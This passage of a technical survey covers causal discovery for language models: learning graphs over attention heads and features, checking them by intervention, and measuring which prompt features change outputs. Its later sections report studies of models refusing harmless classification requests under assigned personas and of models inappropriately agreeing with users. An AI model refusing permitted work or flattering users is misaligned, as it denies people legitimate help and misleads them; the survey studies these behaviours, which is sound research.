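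The clusters passed all four tests on Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, although Xu calls one of the passes weak. The clearest result came from ablating ten heads in OLMo on natural text, which cut the model's accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4% and raised its loss by 1.44. Ablating random groups of heads lowered the loss by 0.12 on average. But all ten heads were in the first two layers, while the general procedure draws the random heads from the whole model, so part of the difference may reflect the importance of early layers. On synthetic text, the unmodified OLMo was right only 1% of the time, so ablation could barely lower its accuracy.

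The fifth test used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Xu first grouped inputs by the experts they used, and found a cluster of 22 heads within one group. The clustering signal was about three standard deviations stronger than in random groupings of the inputs. But ablating the heads lowered the loss by 0.65 on the inputs where Xu had found the cluster and by 1.25 on the others, while random ablations lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.20. The score of the correct token also fell on the first set of inputs, which counts as damage under Xu's criteria, so whether the ablation harmed the model depends partly on the measure. A statistically strong pattern of dependence can therefore pick out heads whose removal lowers the loss.

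### NOTEARS against published circuits

Neither study ran a standard causal discovery algorithm. An obvious test would be to run one on attention heads whose roles researchers have already worked out by intervention, such as those in GPT-2's name-completion circuit.

Mechanistic Validity, a collection of methods for checking claims about circuits, describes such a test in *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*. Its script records the activations of heads and MLPs, fits a graph with NOTEARS, and reports the structural Hamming distance from the published circuit. The documentation treats a distance below five edits as a success but gives no scores. As of May 2026, the PC version was only a placeholder.

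The sample command uses only 40 prompts, and the name-completion circuit has 26 heads. If each head supplies one column, an ordinary regression of one head's column on the other 25 would explain about 64% of its variance by chance (25/39), even if the columns were unrelated. With all of GPT-2's 144 heads and 12 MLPs, there are more columns than prompts, so a regression without a penalty could fit every column exactly.

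How researchers interpret a bad score also matters. According to the first page, a dense learned graph means the algorithm has found many spurious edges. A second page, Mechanistic Validity's *C09 — NOTEARS DAG Discovery*, interprets a dense graph as a sign that the circuit is highly interconnected, and extra edges as possible undiscovered connections. Under the second reading, almost no result would count against the algorithm. Both pages acknowledge that the learned edges may not be causal, and the first recommends checking them by patching.

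The closest published comparison is the CircuitLasso test described earlier, in which regression did about as well as approximate patching. But CircuitLasso uses the known order of the layers, while the NOTEARS script is meant to infer it.

### Reading dependencies from the weights

The residual stream connects almost every component of a language model to every later one, so the known wiring doesn't show which connections matter on a given kind of input. Inferring a graph can show which ones do.

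Researchers can answer part of this question from the weights. *Talking Heads* (2024) recovered the name-completion circuit without running the model, by scoring how well one head's output matches what a later head reads.

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, combined weights with recorded activations. The input to an MLP neuron is a weighted sum of contributions from everything upstream, apart from a normalising factor. They score an upstream component s by the variance of its contribution to neuron i:

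relevance of s to i = (w_i · u_s)² × Var(c_s)

Here u_s is the direction in which s writes to the residual stream, w_i is the direction that neuron i reads, and c_s is the normalised activation of s. For example, a component with an alignment of 0.5 and a variance of 4 scores 1, but one with an alignment of 2 that rarely fires, so its variance is 0.01, scores only 0.04.

The scores were tested by replacing all low-scoring inputs to a neuron with their averages. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, a small set of high-scoring inputs was enough to keep the neuron's activation close to its original value. With the replacement applied to all layers at once and a moderate number of inputs kept per neuron, the models predicted text almost as well as before.

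Unlike a regression, this score can't indicate a direct connection where there is only a pattern in the text. Two neurons that both respond to cookery may be strongly correlated, but if the second doesn't read the direction in which the first writes, the relevance is zero. The score doesn't account for cancellation, so two inputs that always make equal and opposite contributions both get high scores, although together they never change the neuron's activation.

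### The cost of experiments

The usual argument for observation is that it takes less compute. The table below assumes 64 features and 300 prompts, the size of each data table that Meherab and colleagues used for their Causal Concept Graphs, and a small model that can process 100 prompts per second. Each experiment also needs the 300 ordinary runs for comparison.

| Procedure | Forward passes | Time |
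|---|---|---|
| Record all 64 features | 300 | 3 seconds |
| Ablate each feature | 19,200 | 3 minutes |
| Ablate every pair | 604,800 | 1.7 hours |
| Ablate every set of three | 12.5 million | 35 hours |
| Ablate each feature in a dictionary of 32,768 | 9.8 million | 27 hours |
| Ablate every pair in that dictionary | 161 billion | 51 years |

For 64 features, using observation instead of ablation saves about three minutes. Besides the 64 effects on the output, the 19,200 ablation runs also measure how every later feature responds to each ablation. Testing whether each possible arrow is direct takes a separate run for each of the 2,016 pairs, with the features in between held fixed, so it takes as many runs as ablating every pair.

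Computing time rises quickly with the size of the model and the number of components. On Llama-3.1-8B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues needed 97 minutes to patch every attention head separately on their slowest task. On smaller models, the same procedure took seconds to minutes.

Observation is therefore most useful for a large dictionary, where researchers could use a learned graph to choose which few thousand of the half a billion pairs to test. It is also the only option for old records of a model that nobody can run any more.

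### Finding circuits by intervention

Most circuit research starts from interventions. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues introduced automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which begins with the full graph of a model's components. It patches one edge at a time, removes the edge if patching it barely changes the output, and keeps the remaining edges as the circuit.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, extended the idea to SAE features. There are too many features to patch individually, so they used gradients. Let m measure the output, for example the log-probability of "have" minus that of "has". The approximate effect of changing an activation a from its ordinary value to its value on another prompt is

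effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a_other − a_ordinary)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. A similar method scores the edges between features.

A gradient describes only small changes. Suppose m = max(0, a − 1), with a equal to 0.5 on the ordinary prompt and 3 on the other. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0.5 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the two values gives 0.8, and multiplying that by the change in a, 2.5, gives the correct effect of 2. Marks and colleagues used this slower method because the single-gradient estimate was too low in the earliest layers.

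"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested its circuits on new sentences by ablating everything outside them. *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's performance that remains, where 0 means everything is ablated and 1 means the model is intact. On subject–verb agreement, about 100 nodes explained most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so for Gemma-2-2B. When the nodes were neurons instead of features, explaining half the performance took around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma.

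The comparison somewhat favours features, because some of the nodes contain everything an SAE failed to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues also accepted a faithfulness of 0.21 for the circuits they studied in detail, which left the circuits far from complete but small enough to annotate by hand.

More recent methods search for sets of components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' JuntaLearner patches random sets of heads and gradually raises the probability of drawing heads that appeared in sets with large effects. It starts with large sets, which can include both a head and its backup, and then shrinks them. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the task where exact patching took 97 minutes.

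### Combining observation and intervention

Some causal discovery algorithms use both observational and interventional data. Hauser and Bühlmann introduced GIES (greedy interventional equivalence search), an extension of GES, in 2012. The researcher labels each row of data with the variable they set by intervention, if any. When GIES scores a graph, it skips that variable's equation in that row, because the intervention determined the variable's value. It still scores the equations for all the other variables in the row.

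In the chain A → B → C from the first section, observation alone can't rule out A ← B ← C. In the ordinary rows, A rises by about 0.49 for each unit of B (0.8/1.64). In rows where the researcher overwrites B with random values, A does not change with B. If B caused A, the same equation for A would have to fit both sets of rows. No equation can, so the reversed chain scores worse.

DCDI (differentiable causal discovery from interventional data), from 2020, combines the same idea with the continuous optimisation of NOTEARS and uses neural networks in place of linear equations. It can also handle data where the researcher does not know which variables an intervention changed. That is a common problem in genetics but not in transformers, where the researcher chooses which activations to overwrite.

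Much of the benefit of these algorithms comes from finding causal directions, which the layer order already gives. They can still give wrong results when variables have hidden common causes. In the earlier example, for instance, a hidden variable U drives F in layer 3 and, twice as strongly, G in layer 9.

In ordinary rows, G rises by 1 per unit of F. In rows where the researcher replaces F with random values of the same variance, the slope is 0. Suppose GIES gets 300 rows of each kind and the layer order rules out G → F. GIES fits one equation for G to all 600 rows, with a slope of 0.5. Including F improves the log-likelihood by about 32 for a penalty of 3.2, so GIES keeps the false arrow F → G. The arrow disappears if the researcher uses only the rows with random values of F.

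For activations, it may therefore be better to use observational data first and interventional data second. *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) does this for images, estimating candidate edges from observation and then choosing interventions to orient them. In a transformer, the interventions could instead test whether each candidate edge exists.

The number of variables is a further limit. *Sample, estimate, aggregate* (2024) presents a trained model that infers graphs over hundreds of variables in seconds, but an SAE dictionary has tens of thousands of features.

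### Interventions as a yardstick

If a learned edge and an intervention disagree, the intervention is not automatically right.

**Unnatural activations.** An intervention can put the model in a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). Suppose the natural activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius r. One input's activation is at (r, 0) relative to the centre, and another's is at (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first activation with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41r from the centre. They also found unnatural activations with three methods that researchers use on real models, including replacing an activation vector with its SAE reconstruction. Deng and colleagues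 made this replacement in each layer when they steered Gemma.

Grant and colleagues call a departure from ordinary activations harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs leave unused. For example, let G = max(0, F + H − 1.5), where F and H are each 0 or 1 but never both 1 in real text, so G is always 0 there. If a researcher sets F to 1 on a prompt where H is 1, G rises to 0.5. The intervention reveals an arrow from F to G that is present in the model's weights but has no effect on real text. An algorithm that omits this arrow still describes the model's ordinary behaviour correctly.

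The post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways in which ablation experiments often differ, including the value that replaces the original activation. Suppose a feature has the value 2 on every prompt of a task. Replacing it with its average over those prompts changes nothing, but setting it to zero may make the model's answer wrong. Mean ablation therefore measures only the effect of what varies between prompts, while zero ablation also includes the effect of what they all share.

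In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a task where the model has to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but so did circuits from repeated extractions with tokens of the same frequency. Yet the circuits worked almost equally well on each other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A control experiment on small transformers trained to use two different mechanisms did detect the difference.

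Structural Hamming distance counts the edits between a learned graph and the published circuit, but the published circuit is only one of several that would pass the same tests. A learned graph can therefore be many edits away from it and still describe the mechanism equally well.

Many studies test a circuit's components by keeping all the outgoing connections of every selected component. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. So the steering results for whole components in Gemma can't replace a test of the edges between features.

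*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six published circuits against strict criteria. The circuits that researchers had built into a network by hand met the criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

**Interactions.** Ablating one component at a time can miss causes when other components compensate, as in self-repair. Such interactions can be decisive in particular circuits, but it is less clear how much they matter on average. Single ablations were a strong baseline overall when Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared ways of ranking heads over 15 combinations of model and task. They patched the top-ranked heads and measured how much performance the model lost, on a scale where 1 is the loss from patching every head. The average was 0.65 when JuntaLearner ranked the heads, with one setting per model, and 0.64 when the ranking came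 from patching heads one at a time. Holding downstream heads at their ordinary values, which blocks compensation, lowered all the scores on GPT-2 and Llama.

Ablating an SAE feature can also have no effect because the SAE failed to detect the concept, even if the model uses it. In synthetic data, where the true directions are known, an SAE feature can match a true direction almost perfectly but never fire when the corresponding concept is present. This happened for up to 77% of the well-matched features in a degraded dictionary and 9% in a well-trained one. Ablating such a feature changes nothing because its value is already zero, but adding its direction to the activations can still change the output.

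*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a component's exact causal effect varies greatly between inputs. An average over a few prompts is therefore an uncertain estimate, and researchers should report that uncertainty.

### A protocol for testing a learned edge

Suppose an algorithm has returned an arrow from feature F to a later feature G. The following procedure would test that arrow while avoiding most of these problems.

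1. **Set aside new prompts.** Learn the graph on one set of prompts, choose thresholds and the size of the intervention on a second, and run the test on a third with different wording. Fix the list of edges before the test.
2. **Check the order.** F must come from an earlier layer than G, at the same token position or an earlier one. Otherwise F can't affect G within a forward pass, and the edge is false without any experiment.
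3. **Change F and measure G.** Keep the text the same and give F a value that it takes on a similar prompt. Change the activation vector only along F's direction, so that whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. Confirm that F fires on the chosen prompts, since ablating an inactive feature tests nothing.
4. **Separate direct from indirect effects.** Run the test once with the rest of the model free to respond, and once with the graph's other features between F and G held at their ordinary values. An arrow in a causal graph predicts an effect in the second run.
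5. **Check for near-copies.** Repeat the test with every head and MLP between F and G held fixed. If G changes just as much, the residual stream has simply carried F's direction forward to where G reads it.
6. **Compare with other pairs.** Run the same tests on random pairs from the same layers whose features fire about as often. Then test pairs that are as strongly correlated as the learned edges but that the algorithm rejected.
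7. **Repeat the analysis.** Learn the graph again with other random seeds and samples of prompts, try a second kind of replacement value, and ablate likely backups together.

The correlation-only comparison in step 6 is the most informative for causal discovery. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* points out that a stronger observational signal need not mean a larger effect. If learned edges have larger effects under intervention than random pairs, this may show only that correlated features tend to affect each other. The algorithm improves on correlation only if its edges also have larger effects than the correlated pairs it rejected.

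Random baselines are useful even for methods that use gradients. *Beyond Patching* (2026) ranked GPT-2's attention heads in several ways on six tasks. On four of the six, one simple gradient-based ranking did no better than a random order at most circuit sizes. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, replaces each circuit with a random one of the same size to check whether the particular edges matter.

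*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist with several of the same items, including held-out data, interventions, null baselines and stability across seeds. Its example, an explanation of a toy name-completion circuit, passes most of the checks but fails the one for stability.

The main test needs little compute. With 50 learned edges, 50 rejected pairs, 50 random pairs and 300 new prompts, the two runs in step 4 take 90,000 forward passes, or about 15 minutes at the speed assumed earlier. If 35 of the learned edges and 20 of the rejected pairs showed a direct effect, the difference would be about three standard errors. If the counts were 35 and 34, the researcher could have used the correlations without running the algorithm.

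## Which prompt features change the output

People who can't read or change a model's activations can still run a discovery algorithm on a behaviour table. In the resulting graph, only the arrows into the output can describe the model. Arrows between features describe the texts and the people who wrote them.

### Bars, birds and X-rays

Sani and colleagues proposed this design in 2020 for image classifiers. They ran FCI on annotated features and the classifier's prediction, with the sole constraint that the prediction can't cause any feature. The mark at the feature's end of an edge between a feature and the prediction then shows whether the feature is a cause (a tail), a possible cause (a circle) or not a cause (an arrowhead).

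In a simulation, they generated 5,000 images containing horizontal bars (H), vertical bars (V), circles (C) and rectangles (R). A simulated subject responded to each image with a probability that depended only on vertical bars and circles:

log-odds of a response = −0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C

Horizontal bars and circles made rectangles more likely, and the two kinds of bar tended not to appear together. A neural network trained to predict the response from the pixels was right 81% of the time on new images, about the best possible score because the response is partly random.

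Sani and colleagues then left circles, a true cause, out of the table. FCI still returned R ↔ prediction, which correctly indicates that rectangles don't cause the prediction and that the table lacks a common cause of the two. It marked vertical bars as a possible cause. If the network ignores rectangles, R is independent of V given H, and the prediction is independent of H given V, so FCI removes the edges R–V and H–prediction. FCI separated H from the prediction without conditioning on R, so R is a collider and the edge between R and the prediction has an arrowhead at R. By the same reasoning, the edge also has an arrowhead at the prediction.

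A regression on H, V and R would have done worse. It would have given some weight to R, because R carries information about circles, and some to H, because conditioning on R makes H and C dependent.

Sani and colleagues then used two real datasets. To measure how stable each edge was, they ran FCI on many bootstrap samples, which are tables made by drawing rows at random from the original.

| | Birds | Chest X-rays |
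|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,538 | 239 |
| Features | 26 attributes, such as wing shape | 7 findings from radiologists' reports |
| Prediction | One of 9 groups of species | Pneumonia or not |
| Classifier's accuracy | 87% | 75% |
| Bootstrap samples | 50 | 100 |
| Most stable causes or possible causes | Wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lung) |

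Sani and colleagues judged these results by plausibility. They called the assessment subjective and said they had no expertise in birds or lungs. A plausible list is weak evidence, because findings relevant to pneumonia will be associated with the predictions of any reasonably accurate classifier, whichever parts of the image it uses. They did not edit any images to test the graph's edges, and left this to future work. In the simulation, they could easily have added rectangles to images without circles and checked whether the prediction changed.

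### Graphs over the content of a prompt

The closest equivalent for language models is *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026). It studies three models (Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-OSS-20b) on three tasks: diagnosing migraine, sinusitis or influenza from 1,448 synthetic patient descriptions, classifying 2,096 film reviews as positive or negative, and choosing the better of two answers to questions from Reddit. The method has four steps.

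1. The model classifies each text.
2. The same model proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as "light sensitivity", and labels every text for each concept. The label is the set of classes that the concept supports in that text. A headache might support migraine and sinusitis, for example.
3. The model rewrites each text to strengthen or weaken one concept's support for a randomly chosen class. The method keeps a rewrite only if the concept's label changes as intended and no more than one or two other labels change. Each text starts a chain of 11 rounds of rewriting.
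4. A constraint-based algorithm that allows cycles, σ-CG, learns a graph in which the prediction can't cause anything.

For the patient descriptions, all three models proposed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity as variables. These match variables used to generate the texts, but the causal arrows differed between models.

There is no true graph to check these graphs against, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested whether the direct causes of a model's prediction in the graph predict it more accurately than other sets of concepts do. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three models.

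| Task | Direct causes in the graph | Average of other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (3 classes) | 63–67% | 56–61% |
| Film reviews (2 classes) | 80–84% | 75–78% |
| Judging answers (2 classes) | 64–83% | 62–78% |

The comparison is lenient because the other sets could not contain all the direct causes, and many were smaller. By a stricter measure, the set of direct causes ranked among the three best sets in 50% to 100% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. But a set can predict well without containing causes, because features that merely accompany a cause can also be good predictors.

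Another problem is that the same model diagnoses migraine and labels whether light sensitivity supports that diagnosis, so both answers may come from one overall impression of the text. The graph could then show an edge between the label and the diagnosis even if the concept plays no part in the decision. The model may also fit its labels to its diagnosis, but the algorithm can't detect this because the rules of the graph exclude arrows out of the prediction.

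The accepted rewrites would allow a more direct test, because each one changes a chosen concept, and comparing the model's predictions before and after would show whether that concept affects them. In one such comparison, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers in the judging task, and the verdict changed in over 30% of cases. They treated this as a bias to remove and showed each pair in both orders, so answer order does not appear in the graphs.

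*Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (2024) describes an earlier method, COAT, which also has a language model propose factors in texts. A discovery algorithm then finds the target's Markov blanket, the set of factors that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the target. COAT is designed to study the world outside the model. But if the target were a model's output, which comes after every factor in the prompt, the blanket would consist of the output's direct causes, provided there were no hidden common causes.

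### Agreement, refusal and verdicts

Most research on what changes a model's output uses experiments or regressions instead of learned causal graphs. To study refusals of harmless requests, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models on three classification tasks. Each prompt assigned the model one of 15 personas, such as "a Muslim person", and used one of nine wordings. There were too many combinations to run them all, so the study tested each text with ten chosen at random.

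The models refused 14.7% of the time when asked to rate how offensive a text was, 5.6% when asked to rate politeness and 1.4% on logical inference. In a logistic regression, the choice of model had the largest effect on refusal, followed by the task. Compared with the reference persona, the odds of refusal were about 14 times higher for a Black persona and 9 times higher for a White one. Wording had a relatively weak effect.

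Wording has a weak effect when models are pooled, but a large effect in some individual models. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of prompts that let it explain its answer freely, but only 17% of prompts overall. A third of the prompts had this format, so they account for nearly all of the model's refusals. Llama2-13B refused prompts in this format less often than it refused prompts overall (74% versus 87%). Opposite effects like these partly cancel in a regression that pools the models without interaction terms. A causal graph learned from the pooled table could have the same problem.

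In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement with the user, where the model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. They wrote 3,298 messages covering 210 combinations of subject, persuasion tactic, stakes and the user's openness to disagreement. They then gave 14 models the same messages with different preceding text. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Long analytical text unrelated to the user lowered it slightly, so the extra length can't explain the increase.

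*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) notes that research on models used as judges has mostly changed the inputs and measured how the scores moved. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), GPT models chose between immigration applicants in 10,000 randomly generated scenarios, a design taken from survey research. Because each applicant's attributes were random, comparing the choices is enough to estimate how much each attribute matters.

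### Whether a graph is needed at all

Suppose each prompt describes a user's plan and asks for advice. Half the users say they like their plan. Their prompts are long 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the other users. The model endorses the plan in 70% of prompts where the user says they like it and 50% of the others, whether the prompt is long or short.

Two different models could have produced this log. The first is swayed by the user's opinion of the plan. The second responds only to the plan's quality, which the log doesn't include, and endorses 80% of sound plans and 40% of unsound ones. Three quarters of the plans that users like are sound, compared with a quarter of the others. The second model therefore endorses 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70% of the plans users like and 50% of the others, which gives the same table as the first model.

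| Method | Swayed by opinion | Responds to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Compare long and short prompts | Length adds 12 points | Length adds 12 points |
| Regression on opinion and length | Opinion adds 20, length 0 | Opinion adds 20, length 0 |
| FCI | Opinion is a possible cause, length is not | Opinion is a possible cause, length is not |
| Randomly add or remove the opinion and the extra length | Opinion adds 20, length 0 | Opinion adds 0, length 0 |

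Regression and FCI both show that length doesn't affect the output. For the opinion, FCI's circle mark allows for a hidden common cause, whereas someone reading the regression might conclude that the first model is right. Only the rewrite can distinguish the two models. With 1,000 prompts, its margin of error is about 6 points, so a 20-point effect would be clear. The predictive test that Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues used would give the opinion the same score under both models.

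The same experiment works for many features. For each prompt, a researcher flips a separate coin for every feature and writes the text accordingly. A feature's effect is the average output when it is present minus the average when it is absent. The coin flips make each feature independent of all the others and of anything nobody recorded, so this needs neither a graph nor faithfulness. With 4,000 prompts and an output that occurs about half the time, the standard error is about 1.6 points for every feature, whether there are two or twenty. (These are average effects, and finding out which features interact takes more prompts.)

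Researchers who can write the prompts themselves therefore have little need for causal discovery. As with activations, it could still help them choose what to test, or analyse records of a model that nobody can rerun. It is also an option when the features belong to real users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), for example, used linear regression to relate agreement to users' gender and to their ratings of how well the model had understood them, because the researchers could not assign such features at random.

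In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues point out that randomising several attributes at once gives the effect of each with the others held fixed, but can't show how one attribute changes a respondent's beliefs about another. If a profile states both an applicant's country and their English skills, the experiment will miss any effect the country would have by making a model assume poor English. Aklin and colleagues add a second experiment to learn which assumptions respondents make, and combine the two experiments under the usual assumptions of mediation analysis.

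### Rewriting one feature at a time

Randomised rewriting assumes that someone can change one feature of a text without changing the rest. Researchers usually use a language model to do the rewriting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of models that predict human preferences, tells the rewriter to make a response longer but change nothing else, though rewriters don't follow such instructions perfectly.

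In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured the error that arises when a rewrite changes more than the intended feature, and proposed a correction. They studied reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel. Starting with a vowel should not affect the score. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

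Their correction is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite started with a vowel again but still had no typos. It also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is now zero, which is correct. Across the dataset, this estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of the original reviews became increasingly biased. Rewriting 25,000 reviews in both directions cost about $60.

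When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, the plain comparison of unedited texts gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. An algorithm like FCI also works from unedited texts, and can adjust only for correlated features that someone has labelled.

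Double rewriting works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and don't interact with the feature under study. Fixing typos meets the first condition, but adding an opinion lengthens a prompt and removing it shortens the prompt, so the change in length doesn't cancel. One solution is to replace the opinion with a neutral sentence of the same length, much as Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared user profiles with unrelated text.

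Rewriting can also test a learned graph. As with activations, the test compares features that have arrows into the output with equally associated features that have none. The acceptance rule of Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues helps keep other concepts fixed, but it doesn't detect changes in anything the labels leave out, such as typos. It also discards concepts' hardest cases, because it leaves a rewrite out of the table if five more attempts fail.

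Neither the graph nor the experiment can test a feature that nobody thought of. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues instead search a model's activations for the concepts that must change for its behaviour to change. On synthetic data, the concepts they recovered had correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for simpler methods. They also applied the method to refusals by Llama-3.1-8B. The method needs access to the activations, so it can't be used on a closed model.

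### Labels from another model

A person or program has to label the features and outputs in a behaviour table, and language models now do much of this work. Even random mistakes in the labels can create false edges.

In the earlier example of a model swayed by the user's opinion, suppose a labeller misjudges whether an opinion is present in 10% of prompts. Length is easy to measure, so it is always recorded correctly. A long prompt labelled as having no opinion then has a 31% chance of containing one, compared with 3% for a short prompt with the same label. Length therefore helps predict which labels are wrong. As a result, a regression estimates the opinion's effect as 13 points instead of the true 20, and length's effect as 6 points instead of zero.

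FCI has the same problem. With 10,000 prompts, the dependence between length and endorsement given the labelled opinion is about five standard errors from zero, so FCI will almost always keep the false edge, and adding more prompts makes this error more likely.

Random assignment avoids the false edge, but the estimated effect of the opinion may still be too small. If 90% of the prompts that should contain an opinion do, and 10% of the others also do, a true effect of 20 points is estimated as (0.9 − 0.1) × 20 = 16 points. Length still shows no effect, because it was assigned at random.

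Getting the intended feature into the text can be difficult. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked 210 of their messages with two automated judges that weren't given the intended persuasion tactic. Both judges detected that tactic in 76% of the messages, but both rated it the main one in only 23%. The researchers therefore don't treat the tactics as cleanly separate causes.

Mistakes in labelling the output do less harm if they are equally common with and without the feature. If a grader wrongly flags a share f of good answers and misses a share m of bad ones, the measured effect is (1 − f − m) times the true one. If both shares are 8%, a 20-point effect shrinks to about 17 points. Randomisation does not correct for mistakes that depend on the feature. For example, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it began with one of a list of phrases, including "no,". An answer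 such as "No, this text is not offensive" would count as a refusal, and such answers are more likely when the prompt allows a free explanation.

Agreement with human labels can also make a grader look more reliable than it is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples. But when three models graded the same 28,402 responses from human preference datasets, they flagged between 31% and 42% as inappropriate agreement, and any two models gave the same label to only 71% to 78% of the responses. A researcher can relearn the graph with each grader's labels and keep only the edges that appear every time, although this won't remove mistakes that all the graders share.

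### Sampling noise

Sampling the output usually adds noise, although the forward pass does not. The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used temperature 0 for all their tests, and Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues used it for classification.

Sampling at temperature 0 can hide an effect or exaggerate it. If a user's opinion raises the probability of a one-word endorsement from 55% to 60%, the model endorses the plan every time with or without the opinion, so the opinion seems to have no effect. If the opinion raises the probability from 48% to 52%, the answer always flips, and a difference of 4 points looks like 100. Sampling at temperature 1 gives the right difference on average. For one-word verdicts, recording the probability itself is better still, because it gives the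 same difference without sampling noise.

Sampling adds the independent noise that discovery algorithms assume to the output but not to the prompt features, so near-exact relations among those features still cause the same problems.

Repeated samples of one prompt are not independent rows. The model that responds to the quality of the plan endorses sound plans with probability 80% and unsound plans with probability 40%, and the two kinds are equally common. The variance between prompts is 0.04, and the average variance from sampling is 0.20. With ten samples per prompt, the variance of a prompt's average is 0.04 + 0.20/10 = 0.06, a quarter of the 0.24 for a single sample. A table of 10,000 rows from 1,000 prompts therefore estimates the overall endorsement rate only as precisely as 4,000 prompts sampled once each. An algorithm that treats all the rows as independent will underestimate the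 sampling error and keep too many edges.

The noise in a model's outputs can also serve as an experiment. If a model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it, chance decides which response the user sees. *RAW* (2026) uses this to estimate how a refusal affects what users do next. It compares outcomes for the same or similar prompts, because the prompt affects both whether the model refuses and what the user does next. The same design would work for an answer's length, hedging or formatting, as long as these vary when the prompt stays the same.

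## Records of many models and of agents at work

Much of the data on language models comes from people who weren't planning a causal study. Leaderboards collect the test scores of thousands of models, companies log what their agents do, and chat services store conversations. The analyst can't choose which models, tasks or users end up in these records.

### Scores across models

In a leaderboard table, each row is a model and each column contains scores on one benchmark. The columns are strongly correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension also summarises 39 benchmarks well. But *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and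 colleagues, 2023) found three factors among 29 models on 27 tasks, so the structure may depend on which models and tests the analyst pools. Model size is an obvious common cause of the scores, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that existing factor models don't separate it well enough from ability.

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, treat the base model as a common cause. A base model is the pretrained model that others are fine-tuned from, so comparing only models with the same base holds size and pretraining fixed. The Open LLM Leaderboard had scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Jin and colleagues worked out the base of 3,360 of them, mostly from their names and architectures. They fitted the causal graph to the models built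 on four small open models from 2024: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

They assume that the six scores are a linear mixture of three hidden abilities. The mixture and the graph are the same for every base model, but the strengths of the effects can differ. Their algorithm, hierarchical component analysis (HCA), has three steps:

1. For each base model, find combinations of the scores that are statistically independent of each other. These represent separate sources of variation among the fine-tuned models.
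2. For each way of ordering these sources, look for three abilities that fit all four base models, where each ability depends on its own source and on the abilities before it.
3. Keep the ordering that leaves the noise terms closest to independent.

In the resulting graph, arrows run from general ability to instruction following, from instruction following to mathematics, and directly from general ability to mathematics. Jin and colleagues named each ability after the benchmark it tracks most closely: BBH (varied reasoning tasks), IFEval (following precise instructions) and MATH.

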